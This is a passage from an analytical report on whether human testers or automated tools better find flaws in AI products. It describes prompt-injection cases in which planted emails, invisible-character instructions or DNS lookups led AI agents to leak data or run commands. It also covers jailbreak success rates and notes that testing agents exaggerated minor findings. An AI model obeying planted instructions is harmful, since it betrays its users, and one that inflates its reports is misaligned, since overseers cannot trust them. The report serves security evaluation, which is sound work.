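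OpenAI also observed attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Of all these cases, this is the most direct claim that a program found something people had missed. But OpenAI doesn't say how many such strategies there were, or whether people found any that the program missed. The program could also try attacks in a simulator first and see the agent's reasoning, which is hidden from outsiders. OpenAI doesn't say whether its human testers could do the same.

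### A month of disclosures by one researcher

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published reports on AI products almost daily in August 2025. *Wrap Up*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 29 posts, covering products such as ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), his later paper on the project, counts more than two dozen previously unknown flaws. Some of them let planted text run commands on a developer's computer or send out data without a click. In the blog's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger writes that he spent much of the year reviewing and exploiting agents and working with vendors on fixes.

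Many of the flaws recur across products. Instructions written in invisible characters worked on Google's Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf. Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer could leak data through DNS requests, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes the reported flaws as classic prompt injection problems.

Scanners are well suited to repeating a known attack. Once a person has shown that invisible instructions work on one coding assistant, a program can plant them in a file and check whether other assistants follow them. Someone still has to work out which files each assistant reads and what behavior would show that it followed the instructions.

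### Ten cases by origin

The table groups ten of these cases by what their finders credit.

| Product | Failure | Finder | Tool's part in the discovery | Context that made it serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System tested by Microsoft, not named | Model wrote a script that extracted private data | Microsoft's testers | None; they wrote the prompts by hand | The script could call internal functions that reached users' data |
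| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email made it leak confidential text | Aim Labs | None mentioned by Ravia | Copilot reads strangers' emails alongside company files |
| GitHub Copilot | Planted text could run commands | Rehberger | None mentioned in his list of posts | The assistant works on the developer's own computer |
| Video-processing service | Crafted file exposed internal resources | Microsoft's testers | Scan of services came first | The outdated component could reach the internal network |
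| GitHub's connection for AI agents | Private projects copied to a public one | Invariant Labs | Analyser found the flaw; people built the demonstration | One agent could open both kinds of project |
| OpenClaw | Malicious link gave an attacker control | Ethiack and depthfirst | Each firm's program found the flaw; people extended it | The assistant can run commands on its owner's machine |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Agent sent a resignation letter | OpenAI | Trained attacker wrote the attack | The agent can send email as the user |
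| Lilli | Open access to the database | CodeWall | Agent found and exploited the flaw | The database held staff conversations and the assistant's instructions |
| Vision language model | Obeyed harmful instructions written on a picture | Microsoft's testers | Not stated | The model refused similar requests typed as text |
| Image generator | Gender bias | Microsoft's testers, who labelled the images | Not stated | Ordinary users could get stereotyped pictures without asking for them |

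None of these finders credits a program that simply sends stock prompts. The tools that found serious flaws were AI agents, a trained attacker and analysers built for a particular kind of weakness. The one stock scanner on record, ZAP, missed its target. Stock scanners may still find serious flaws that go unreported, because a company that runs one on its own chatbot and fixes what turns up has little reason to announce it.

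The tools' successes are also more recent. Microsoft's cases date from October 2024 or earlier and EchoLeak from early 2025, while Atlas, OpenClaw and Lilli date from December 2025 onwards. OpenAI reported GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine in 2026. The older cases are therefore weak evidence of what current tools would have missed.

### What the finder had to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why application context matters. The same language model could help people write fiction or summarise patients' medical records, and a failure with medical records could do far more damage.

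With the GitHub flaw, the agent took only actions it was allowed to take, which were reading bug reports, opening the owner's private projects and proposing changes to public ones. Invariant Labs emphasises that GitHub's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem on its own. To recognise the failure, someone has to know that the owner wanted the private projects to stay private.

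Lilli's database flaw would be serious in any product, but it was worse in this one because the same database held the instructions that told Lilli how to answer. An intruder who could write to it could change the advice that consultants received without touching any code. Michael D'Angelo concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the way in was ordinary and that the AI layer increased the possible damage. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes its own testing tool. CodeWall said an attacker could have changed the instructions, but didn't claim to have changed any itself.

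A program can acquire some of this knowledge. Willison's three conditions cover EchoLeak, the GitHub flaw and much of Rehberger's list, and a program could check for those conditions if it had a list of a product's tools and permissions. CodeWall's agent seems to have understood what it had reached, since it wrote "This is devastating" in its reasoning log after counting the messages and users.

Harms that involve no stolen data or unauthorised access are harder to encode. A permission list would not have suggested testing how a chatbot speaks to bereaved people, and it wouldn't help much with a company's habits. In the online shop, a program could discover that the support assistant reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds. But somebody would have to tell it that nobody checks refunds at weekends, so a fraud that starts on Friday night could run until Monday.

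### What finders leave out

The finders in all of these accounts chose what to publish. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for a range of high-profile organisations with public policies on reporting flaws, and that it picked McKinsey. CodeWall reported only that break-in and did not say whether the agent had tried and failed elsewhere, so the $20 and two hours cover only a successful attempt. Counting failed runs made each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions on Crucible many times more expensive, and the effect here could be larger or smaller. Ethiack gives the time for OpenClaw without saying how many other products Hackian had tested.

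People leave out their failures too. Ravia mentions a few dead ends in the EchoLeak research but doesn't give the total hours. Rehberger lists the products he broke, although one of his posts covers the $500 he spent testing Devin. He also chose cases to make a point. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) describes the project's purpose as raising awareness of the risks and drawing attention to vendors who don't respond to reports.

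Most of the finders also sell security products or services. Ravia's account ends by describing the guardrails Aim Labs has developed, and Invariant Labs recommends its own scanner and guardrails. CodeWall invites companies to try its agent, and Ethiack offers a free trial. A firm that sells an automated tester has an incentive to give it as much credit as possible.

CodeWall says there was no "human-in-the-loop", although Price had set the criteria for the target. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* credits Milanta and Beurer-Kellner with the GitHub exploit, but they credit their analyser. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Hijack OpenClaw AI Assistant* credits researchers at depthfirst with finding a flaw that the firm says its program found. A count of human and automated discoveries based on news coverage would therefore differ from one based on the firms' own accounts.

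The size of a flaw is even harder to check than its origin. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. Kiledjian, who had no part in the test, thinks the flaw is probably real but objects that CodeWall did not separate the data its agent could have reached from the data it opened or copied. CodeWall published no screenshots, attack text or other proof. McKinsey's investigation found no evidence that the researcher had accessed client data, which could be true even if the agent could have reached all of it. CodeWall calls the 57,000 accounts "every employee on the platform", but says McKinsey has just over 43,000 staff. Former staff might account for the difference, but CodeWall does not explain it.

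The product's owner may also influence the account. According to Price, McKinsey's team proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote about their own products or testing, and could decide which flaws to describe and when.

These reports can show that a kind of flaw exists and that a person or program could find it. They can't show how often either one succeeds, because nobody counted the searches that found nothing. Companies with their own testers could count these. Microsoft's team has carried out more than 80 operations and chose to describe a handful. A table of what it tried in each operation, by hand and with PyRIT, including the attempts that failed, would be far better evidence than those few examples.

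## What testers and their customers report

Published accounts of serious flaws mostly record successes. Testers have also described their everyday work in company papers and interviews, and their customers have said in surveys how much of the testing they would automate. These sources include details that lists of famous flaws leave out, such as how much time goes into judging results and how experienced the testers are. However, much of this evidence is opinion, and several of the companies that collect the opinions sell testing.

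### Why Microsoft and OpenAI still use people

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's AI red team had to automate because testing everything by hand became impractical. The company was building many more AI products than before, and they had become more complicated. They handled images and sound as well as text, and some could act on a user's behalf. With the automated tool PyRIT, testers can try far more techniques than they could by hand, and repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work.

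Microsoft built PyRIT and has reason to praise it, so its testers' warning against using such tools to replace people carries some weight. The testers rely on people to decide which risks to test first and to describe new kinds of harm, because a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models) can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. They also rely on people to judge specialist content, cultural differences and emotional effects.

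The evidence on culture is mixed. Testers attacked Microsoft's Phi-3.5 language models, which the company had post-trained only in English, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. A program could run most of that test, because it needs little more than translated attacks. Translation doesn't help when the same reply is harmless in one country and offensive in another. For example, an online shop's assistant might suggest wine as a replacement gift to a customer who has just mentioned Ramadan, which a list of jailbreaks wouldn't cover.

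On emotional effects, Bullwinkel and colleagues write that only people can assess the full range of interactions that users might have with a system. They advise testers to ask themselves how a reply might come across in different situations and whether it makes them uncomfortable. The advice is reasonable, but the claim that only people can do this is an opinion, because the paper didn't test whether a language model would rate such replies much as people do.

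*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why OpenAI recruits testers from outside the company: to discover new risks, look for ways around existing safeguards, add specialist knowledge and provide an independent judgement.

Their best example of a new risk is a fault that testers found in GPT-4o's speech feature, which sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. This could happen without an attacker provoking it, and a program would have caught it only if somebody had thought to compare the voices. OpenAI later built an automatic check that compares them. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E used "visual synonyms" to get sexually explicit pictures past the filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Scientists also assessed how well the o1 models could write protocols for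 biology experiments, which most security testers could not have judged.

The fourth purpose is independence. The public has less reason to trust a company's tests of its own product, so a company might want outsiders to examine its model even if its own program found twice as many flaws as they did. Ahmad and colleagues note, however, that outside testers may have interests of their own, because early access to new models can help their research or businesses.

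OpenAI finds outside testers most valuable where no reliable benchmark exists yet, such as when a model gains a new ability or type of input. This need for people is partly temporary, because a risk that testers have described can become an automatic test. Ahmad and colleagues also expect that as models improve at specialised subjects, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. They hope better automated methods will free human testers for the most valuable work.

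Neither company gives counts to support its reasons, but the reasons are plausible, and the accounts are good evidence of how two experienced teams divide the work. Both accounts describe the tools of 2024, before GPT-Red and the AI agents that broke into Lilli and OpenClaw.

### A weekend of judging by hand

At the second Generative Red Team event (GRT 2), held at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, participants all attacked the same language model through Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. The organisers tried to make clear in advance what counted as a flaw. It had to be behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. Participants also had to show statistically that their input was likely to produce bad output, not just that it had done so once.

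CSET, which attended, reported that even with these rules, the manual judging kept a team busy nonstop through the weekend. Inspect made it less tedious to send the same prompt many times, but it couldn't help users decide what kinds of failure to look for. CSET expects organisations that automate this work to still need specialists in whatever the product does.

The event shows how much work the judging took, but the organisers did not compare their judges with a program. A language model might have settled the easy reports and left the doubtful ones to the judges. CSET listed how far such testing can be automated as an open question.

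CSET also noticed that most people at the conference used "AI red teaming" to mean prompting a language model, and treated attacks on the surrounding software as separate work. A tester who says that AI red teaming needs people may therefore be talking about finding harmful replies, without having a view on who should look for software flaws such as an outdated video program.

### Who the human testers are

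The "human red teamers" in research papers may have less experience than readers expect. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including outsourced testers, engineers, product managers and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year of experience.

Ren and colleagues found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed invisible until after a product's release. Noticing such harms is one of the main jobs Microsoft's team gives to people. Ren and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the organisations, which resisted change and did little research on who would use the product. They recommend such research, and red teaming throughout a product's development. Hiring people therefore doesn't guarantee the kind of human judgement Microsoft describes.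 A new tester with no information about the customers may do little better than a program at finding harms that depend on them.

The sample is small, and the researchers found participants through social networks and referrals, so the averages may not hold for the profession. They also excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories, because that work did not concern harm to users.

Another interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 22 practitioners, some of them students. The researchers chose interviews because outsiders can rarely watch the work. Companies keep their red teaming confidential, and academics usually do too until they publish. Interviews can reveal why testers prefer one method to another, but an interviewer who hasn't seen the test results can't check whether the preferred method finds more.

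Automation may also affect how people become experts. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push to automate red teaming with the automation of content moderation, and argues that automation should complement human judgement and leave testers room to develop their skills. If programs take over the simple attacks, beginners like many of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed could lose the work they learn from.

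On the other hand, much of that work is unpleasant. Bullwinkel et al. and Ahmad et al. both warn that reading disturbing output can harm testers' mental health, and Ahmad et al. say one benefit of automation is that testers spend less time on such material. This is a reason to automate even where programs find no more than people do.

### What fell from 29% to 9%

A widely reported figure on customers' opinions comes from Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026*, published in June 2026. Cobalt sells penetration tests (pentests), in which testers attack a client's systems with permission and report the flaws. It surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners and compared the results with those of a similar survey from 2025. The figure fell from 29% to 9% between the two surveys, but accounts differ on what it measured.

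| Account | What fell from 29% to 9% |
|---|---|
| Cobalt | Preference for full automation (given as a 20-point drop) |
| Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) | Teams happy to let automated tools cover all their testing |
| OODA Loop (2026) | Organisations willing to rely on AI-powered penetration testing for their security needs |
| Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026) | Security professionals who support relying entirely on automation |
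| Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* | Organisations relying entirely on AI automation |

Four of the five accounts describe what organisations prefer. Muncaster instead describes what they do, but Cobalt's own wording contradicts him. The 9% is therefore the share who would like to leave all their testing to programs, and the survey doesn't show that a fifth of companies stopped leaving all their testing to programs.

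The question also concerned security testing of any software, so the 9% is not the share of companies that trust programs to test their chatbots. The press coverage makes this easy to misread. Muncaster's headline refers to "automated AI vulnerability scanning", in which "AI" describes the scanner, but his article gives the complexity of AI products as a big reason for the loss of trust. Help Net Security reports the 9% in an article about flaws in AI products. The figure is relevant to AI products only indirectly, because a customer who won't leave a website entirely to a scanner probably won't leave a support assistant to one either.

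Cobalt also reported that 47% preferred a hybrid model, up 22 points in a year. Bright Defense, which sells testing itself, adds that another 44% supported automation for lower-risk systems. Muncaster gives 47% for both, which looks like a slip. The 47%, the 44% and the 9% for full automation add up to exactly 100%, so they were probably the three possible answers to one question. If so, the 2025 answers must have been 29% for full automation, 25% for the hybrid model and 46% for low-risk automation. Support for automating low-risk systems barely moved, and the hybrid model's gain came almost entirely from full automation. No share is left for people who wanted no automation, either because nobody did or because the survey didn't offer that answer.

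It isn't clear what respondents understood by a hybrid model. Bright Defense describes automation working alongside human experts, while Help Net Security describes programs testing the less important systems and people testing the rest. Under the second arrangement, a person and a program might never test the same product.

With samples of about 450, chance could explain a change of around five points, but the drop was 20. The result is weaker if the 2025 sample had a different mix of people, because answers can depend heavily on who responds. In the 2026 survey, 57% of leaders said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Since the two groups disagreed this much about something that could be checked against company records, they may also disagree about what automated tools can do.

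### What customers can know about missed flaws

In the same survey, 78% of security teams said that automated tools had failed to find critical flaws. The figure counts teams that have had this happen at all, so it doesn't show how often scanners miss flaws. A team whose nightly scans overlooked one serious flaw in five years would count the same as a team whose scanner missed something every week.

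Customers learn that a test missed a flaw only when something else reveals it, such as a later test by a person, or an intruder. If people always test after scanners, customers will often see people find what a scanner missed and seldom see the reverse. Flaws that both miss don't affect anyone's opinion. The published results include no comparable figure for human testers, who also miss flaws, as McKinsey's outside testers reportedly did with Lilli.

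It is also unclear which kind of automated tool the respondents had in mind. Andrew Obadiaru, who heads security at Cobalt, told Muncaster that unguided AI tools of the newest kind would produce more false alarms and serious misses than existing scanners. Muncaster's article gives no evidence for this prediction, but the prediction suggests that the respondents were judging mainly by scanners. Their answers may therefore have little bearing on trained attacker models like GPT-Red.

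Cobalt also has a financial interest in the survey's results. It earns money from human testers, whom the survey makes look valuable, and according to Bright Defense it launched an automated pentest on July 23, 2026, four weeks after publishing the survey. A result that favours combining the two would suit a company that sells both.

### Asking the testers

Surveys of testers give even more lopsided results. Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* reports that only 1% of professional pentesters considered AI-only scanning effective for finding serious, exploitable flaws. When asked which model was best for finding complex flaws, 58% chose penetration testing as a service and 15% chose public bug bounties, in which companies pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. Testers know their tools well, but their income depends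 on the need for them, and Cobalt sells penetration testing as a service.

In a newer Cobalt survey, using data from September 2026, 98% of pentesters used AI at least a little. Only 2% were comfortable letting it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision, IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026) reported. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, said the 2% "probably aren't the best pen testers".

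That second question measures testers' comfort with AI, not AI's ability. A tester might believe that a program could carry out the attack and still refuse to let it run unsupervised, because it might delete a client's data or enter a system outside the agreed limits, and the tester would have to explain this to the client. Together, the 2% and the 98% describe people who use AI all the time but watch what it does. Like the June survey, this one covered testing in general.

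*AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 158 practitioners by Pentest-Tools.com, which makes testing software, covers the testing of AI products. All the respondents already used AI-assisted tools, so the sample excluded the people most opposed to them. Of the respondents, 49.4% tested AI systems only when somebody specifically asked them to. For this group, whether anybody requests a test matters more than whether people or programs do the testing. Only 20.3% had a set procedure for sorting through large numbers of AI-generated findings. This points to work left for people after the program has finished, because somebody has to work out which findings are real.

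### Cobalt's record of AI flaws

Cobalt's test records are better evidence than its opinion surveys, because they document flaws that testers reported. Cyentia Institute and Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* analysed more than 16,500 Cobalt pentests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. In tests of AI and language model applications, 32% of findings were high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Organisations had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but the lowest rate for any type of test.

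Out of 100 findings in AI products, about 32 were serious, and organisations had fixed about 12 of those. Muncaster applies this 38% fix rate to all flaws in language model applications, but Cyentia Institute reports it only for high-risk findings.

Help Net Security lists three reasons why the fixes lag. Few employees understand both security and AI, many AI projects are too new to have settled procedures, and a flaw in the model may need a fix from the company that supplies it. The online shop could correct its own refund code in an afternoon, but if its rented model follows instructions hidden in emails, the shop can only add safeguards around the model until the supplier fixes it.

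The high-risk share is weaker evidence for choosing between people and programs than it may appear. It is a share of findings, so it would rise if testers of AI products reported fewer trivial flaws, even if they found no more serious ones. The figures also don't separate flaws that a tester found by hand from those that a tool found first. Companies may pay for a test mainly when an AI product worries them, which would make the tested products worse than average. The figures do show that serious flaws are common in the AI products of Cobalt's clients, but finding more of them wouldn't help much if two thirds of those already found stay unfixed.

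Better testing of products would not prevent every incident either. About one in five organisations in Cobalt's survey confirmed an incident involving AI, and the most common cause, at 44%, was staff using unapproved AI tools. Prompt injection came fifth, at 34%. One in five is about 90 organisations, so the order of the causes could easily change in another sample. But neither a scanner nor an expert testing the shop's assistant would discover that an employee had pasted the customer list into another chatbot.

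### HackerOne's researchers and the refund problem

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for companies, so its business depends on outside researchers. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* that AI is good at finding familiar types of bug in large numbers, but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works. In these business logic flaws, the software does what its programmers wrote, but someone can use it in a way the business never intended.

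One of her examples is a refund process that someone can abuse. The shop's assistant might correctly refund a customer $100 for a broken kettle, then do it again every week. Each refund follows the rules, so a scanner would find nothing wrong, but a person who knew how often kettles break would notice the problem.

Sprague cited HackerOne's own 2026 research report, in which 72% of the researchers who responded named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. She called this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive" because it shows where researchers are finding opportunities, not how long people will keep an advantage. In the same report, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards. Researchers may be moving to business logic because programs can't find these flaws, because programs have made simple bugs less profitable, or because AI now helps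 them with harder bugs. Business logic flaws may also still be a small category, even if they are growing fast.

Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities more than tripled (up 222%), while the number of programmes that included AI systems doubled in two years. If both figures cover the same period, the average such programme received about 1.6 times as many valid reports as before. That fits with researchers getting better at testing AI products, though newer products may simply have more flaws.

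HackerOne's payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but this isn't evidence against automation, because people may not have found the flaws unaided. Sprague said that HackerOne can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a report, and that many good reports now involve both. The company pays for valid findings either way.

HackerOne's figures on volume may be its most useful for a company considering automation. Since January 2025, submissions across bug bounty platforms had grown to 2.8 times their earlier level and valid reports to 1.9 times, so the valid share has fallen by about a third. Most of the other submissions are duplicates, spam, out of scope or merely informative, and some are still waiting for a decision. Sprague said AI makes it easy to write a convincing report, but checking its claims can still take a lot of time. About 70% of security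 leaders said confirmed findings were already arriving faster than their teams could deal with them.

She ranked business logic as the hardest part of the work to automate, harder than combining several small flaws into one attack, which she said models were getting better at. She said this was because the code may not show why a refund needs approval or who should be able to authorise a payment. A model can test such cases once somebody supplies the context, and she would not predict how long the human advantage would last. By her reasoning, that depends partly on the customer, because a shop that writes down its refund rules, the reasons for them and the frauds it has already suffered will give a program much of what an expert tester would otherwise have to ask about.

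## Vendors' claims that automation can replace human testers

Companies that sell automated testing claim that it is faster than human testing, covers more, or succeeds more often in its attacks. A few people go further and argue that it makes human testers unnecessary. Each claim needs its own evidence. A program could try a thousand attacks on the online shop's support assistant in an hour and break it more often than a person would, but the shop might still need somebody to notice that one customer makes a claim for a broken kettle every week.

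The table's examples of the first and third claims come from Dreadnode's *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. The second comes from CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that has agreed to buy Dreadnode. The fourth comes from *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*, an Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece about security testing in general, not the testing of AI products.

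| Claim | Example | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | Dreadnode, May 2026: "Weeks compress to hours" | One test that took three hours |
| Covers more | CrowdStrike, November 2026: "continuously test every AI model, application, and agent" | A list of features |
| Succeeds more often | Dreadnode, May 2026: "69.5% success rates versus 47.6% for manual efforts" | Records of the puzzle platform Crucible |
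| Makes human testers unnecessary | Infosecurity Magazine, May 2026: "the beginning of the end of human pen testing" | The writer's own trials, without figures |

CrowdStrike was describing a product it had not yet put on sale. "Covers" is also ambiguous, because a program that runs the same hundred attacks on every agent a company owns covers all the agents but perhaps few of the ways each could do harm. CrowdStrike also plans to have people review the program's findings and correct their severity, so it isn't claiming that testers are unnecessary.

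### An agent that writes the test

In a paper from Dreadnode, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, Will Pearce and Nick Landers describe an AI agent that tests other AI systems. They think PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo leave too much work to the tester, who has to choose an attack, write or configure a script, interpret the output and start again if the attack fails.

The tester tells the agent in plain language the target, the goal and perhaps the type of attack. The agent writes and runs a Python script, collects the results and files a report. It remembers the target and goal, so the tester can ask for another attack without repeating them. The tester can also ask which attack to use. If a model resists single messages, for instance, the agent recommends attacks that build up over a conversation.

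The agent's library contains more than 45 attack methods, 450 transforms and 130 scorers for judging replies. The attack methods include well-known ones from research, such as the conversational attack Crescendo. A transform rewrites a request, for example by translating it or wrapping it in a role-play.

In November, CrowdStrike credited Dreadnode with more than 100 attack strategies. Either Dreadnode's library more than doubled in six months or the two companies count strategies differently, so library size is a poor way to compare products.

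### What the 85% counted

Dreadnode tested the agent on Llama Scout, a language model Meta released in 2025, with no product built around it. The agent pursued 68 goals from Dreadnode's own collection, all aimed at getting the model to produce harmful or biased content. It used three attack methods, with four transforms or none, and made 674 attacks, averaging about 11 tries each.

Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, although garak's documentation advises against using one model for both jobs. Kimi K2 scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how fully Llama Scout had complied. Dreadnode's platform used this score and the type of goal to assign each finding a severity.

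Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%. They don't explain how they calculated it, but it matches the 573 findings they list from 674 attacks. They also list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals, so at least 152 of the 573 findings must have been refusals. Exactly 152 findings have the lowest severity in the table, which covers scores of 0.3 or slightly more, so the 85% probably includes refusals that the judge gave some credit. Without refusals, the rate is 62%, or 59.5% for full jailbreaks alone.

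The rates for the three attack methods don't fit the 85% either. Dreadnode gives 100% for two and 96% for the third, and no mixture of those can average 85%. The three rates may be per goal instead of per attack.

Llama Scout also seems to have been easy to break. Attacks without any transform succeeded 80% of the time by Dreadnode's count. The researchers don't report how often the model complied with a plain request, so it is hard to tell how much the agent's attacks added.

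One finding with a perfect score was a job advertisement for a software engineer written in gendered language. That would matter a great deal in a recruitment firm's assistant but very little in the shop's, which has no reason to write job advertisements. The severity rating couldn't reflect this difference because the model had no information about the application.

On Dreadnode's platform, testers can correct the judge's decisions, which updates the company's figures. Dheekonda and colleagues recommend this because automated judges can give inflated scores, for example by scoring a reply full of safety warnings as a complete jailbreak. They don't report whether anybody corrected the Llama Scout results.

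### The weeks that nobody timed

The Llama Scout test took about three hours from the first instruction to the finished report. Dheekonda and colleagues write that this "directly validates" their claim that the agent turns weeks of work into hours. Their estimate of weeks may be reasonable, because Dheekonda helped write Microsoft's papers on PyRIT and on the company's 100 product tests, so he knows how long such work takes. But they cite no source for the estimate and didn't time anyone doing the same test without the agent.

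The paper's title promises hours, but a full test takes days, according to its limitations section. The three-hour test used three of the library's 45 or more attack methods and four of its 450 or more transforms.

The weeks are also the time a tester spends choosing attacks and assembling scripts for tools like PyRIT, not attacking a product by hand, so Dreadnode is comparing two ways of running automated attacks. Microsoft made much the same claim for PyRIT in 2024. Both companies may be right, since PyRIT saves people from writing every attack and Dreadnode's agent saves them from writing PyRIT scripts. Customers can't tell from either claim how long an expert tester would take to find the same flaws.

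In the case study, the tester only described the objectives and reviewed the results. Dheekonda and colleagues write that the agent "does not replace human judgment" and that people should decide what to test, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept. The case study involved little of this judgment, because Dreadnode's collection supplied the goals. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

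### Vijil's 1.5 times

In October 2026 Vijil released DART, a testing system in which several AI agents attack another agent over many messages and change tactics according to its replies. Help Net Security's *Vijil DART tests AI agents for security flaws and policy violations* reports that DART's attack success rate on the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark was 1.5 times that of its closest competitor. DART did better in nine of twelve tasks, which covered fields such as customer service, medicine and travel.

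The announcement doesn't name the competitor or give either success rate. The ratio would be the same for 60% against 40% and for 3% against 2%. The ratio does imply that the competitor scored at most 67%, since DART can't have scored above 100%. The number of attempts each system had is also unclear.

Even with these details, the result would not show whether DART could replace human testers, because none took part. If DART scored 60% and its competitor 40%, an expert tester given the same tasks might have scored 20% or 90%. The result could help a company that has already decided to buy an automated attacker choose between two.

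Vijil also claims that DART doesn't need to be told which vulnerabilities to look for and, in the words of its announcement, "finds them on its own." This claim matters more to anyone thinking of replacing people, since choosing what to look for is a large part of an expert tester's job. But a benchmark sets the goals in advance, so the 1.5 figure can't support it. DART also comes with lists of known risks and can work from a customer's own list. This is a sensible design, but it means that people have already identified some of the risks DART looks for.

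### The case for replacement

Companies may soon have far more AI agents than people can test. Vijil cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, compared with fewer than 15 in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a human penetration test often takes six to ten days. At six days each, testing 150,000 agents would take about 4,100 testers a year of 220 working days.

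Products also change faster than people can test them. The wait for a human tester can be as long as six weeks, according to the same article. If a shop edited its assistant's instructions every Friday, the assistant could be six versions past the one that worried the shop by the time the tester arrived, and the report would be out of date within a week. A program can test each version before customers see it.

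Automated testing can also be cheap. Vijil's chief executive, Vin Sharma, said DART saves "weeks of effort and tens of thousands of dollars" compared with manual testing and other alternatives. CodeWall said the model usage for its attack on McKinsey's assistant cost $20.

Results from 2026 make the vendors' argument much stronger than it was in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, and CodeWall's agent found a flaw that McKinsey's outside testers had reportedly missed. The investment firm a16z, which backed Promptfoo, writes that autonomous systems "in some cases outperform" human researchers in hacking challenges and are climbing the public rankings of bug bounty programmes.

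Infosecurity Magazine's writer also argues that two people who test the same application often report completely different flaws, and that a tester who finds little may exaggerate minor problems so that the client has something to fix. The writer compared several AI tools with human testers and found that the tools were much faster, with "identical or better accuracy". Someone persuaded by these claims could reasonably ask what a person adds by testing one version of a product once a year.

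### Replies

The number of agents means that companies need automated testing, but it doesn't show that they can do without human testers. Nobody was going to test 150,000 agents by hand, so without automation most of them would go untested. Gartner's figure is also a forecast, and many of the agents will probably do small jobs in which a failure would do little harm. A company could still hire a person to test the few that handle money or medical records.

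Retesting after every change works best for failures that somebody has already described. If a shop starts letting its assistant change delivery addresses, last month's tests may all still pass even though a thief can now redirect other people's parcels. A program that examines an agent's tools, as garak's Agent Breaker does, might detect the danger without human help. Vijil claims in its announcement that DART can do this sort of thing, but offers no evidence.

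The cost of running attacks doesn't include the time people spend checking the results. Dreadnode's agent produced 573 findings in three hours. At ten minutes each, checking them by hand would take about 95 hours, or 12 working days. Checking only the 232 findings rated critical would take nearly five days. A company could check a sample or trust the judge, but it would have to accept errors like the refusals that seem to have been counted in the 85%.

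Infosecurity Magazine's writer, who wants AI to take over, also disagrees with Vijil about the price. The article calls AI "horrendously expensive to run" and says many commercial models cost enough to pay for a whole in-house testing team. This may not conflict with CodeWall's $20, which paid for a single successful attack on one target, but it makes falling cost a weaker argument for automation than the size of the workload or the speed of change.

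AI agents are also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved one Crucible puzzle in only one run out of ten. The firm Irregular found that agents exaggerated minor findings when they had no clear sign of success, a fault that Infosecurity Magazine's writer criticizes in people. Differences between human testers are also useful, because two people who find different flaws find more together than either does alone.

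The writer's trials are hard to assess. The article names one open-source tool, the Cybersecurity AI Framework, but none of the commercial ones. It doesn't give the number of tests or of the flaws each side found or missed, or explain how the writer measured accuracy. The writer also concedes that the tools sometimes hallucinate, have trouble with mobile apps and will need years to satisfy compliance rules, and so expects people to stay involved for some time.

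OpenAI has published too little about the human testers behind its 13% figure for customers to rely on the comparison, and CodeWall's result is a single success.

Some firms that sell testing also argue against replacement. Edgescan points out that people made the same prediction about earlier scanners: "Each one changed the work. None of them replaced the tester." That history is a reason to be wary of such predictions, but it is weak evidence about current tools, because some AI agents can plan an attack and the earlier scanners couldn't. NCC Group, a security consultancy, expects AI-assisted tools to do most routine scanning of web applications within years, but it compares their results to a map and asks what they leave out. Peapell argues in *Human-led, AI-assisted testing* that AI won't replace penetration testers "yet". All three have an interest in human testing, but NCC Group and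 Peapell expect its share of the work to shrink or allow that it might.

### Who owns the testing tools

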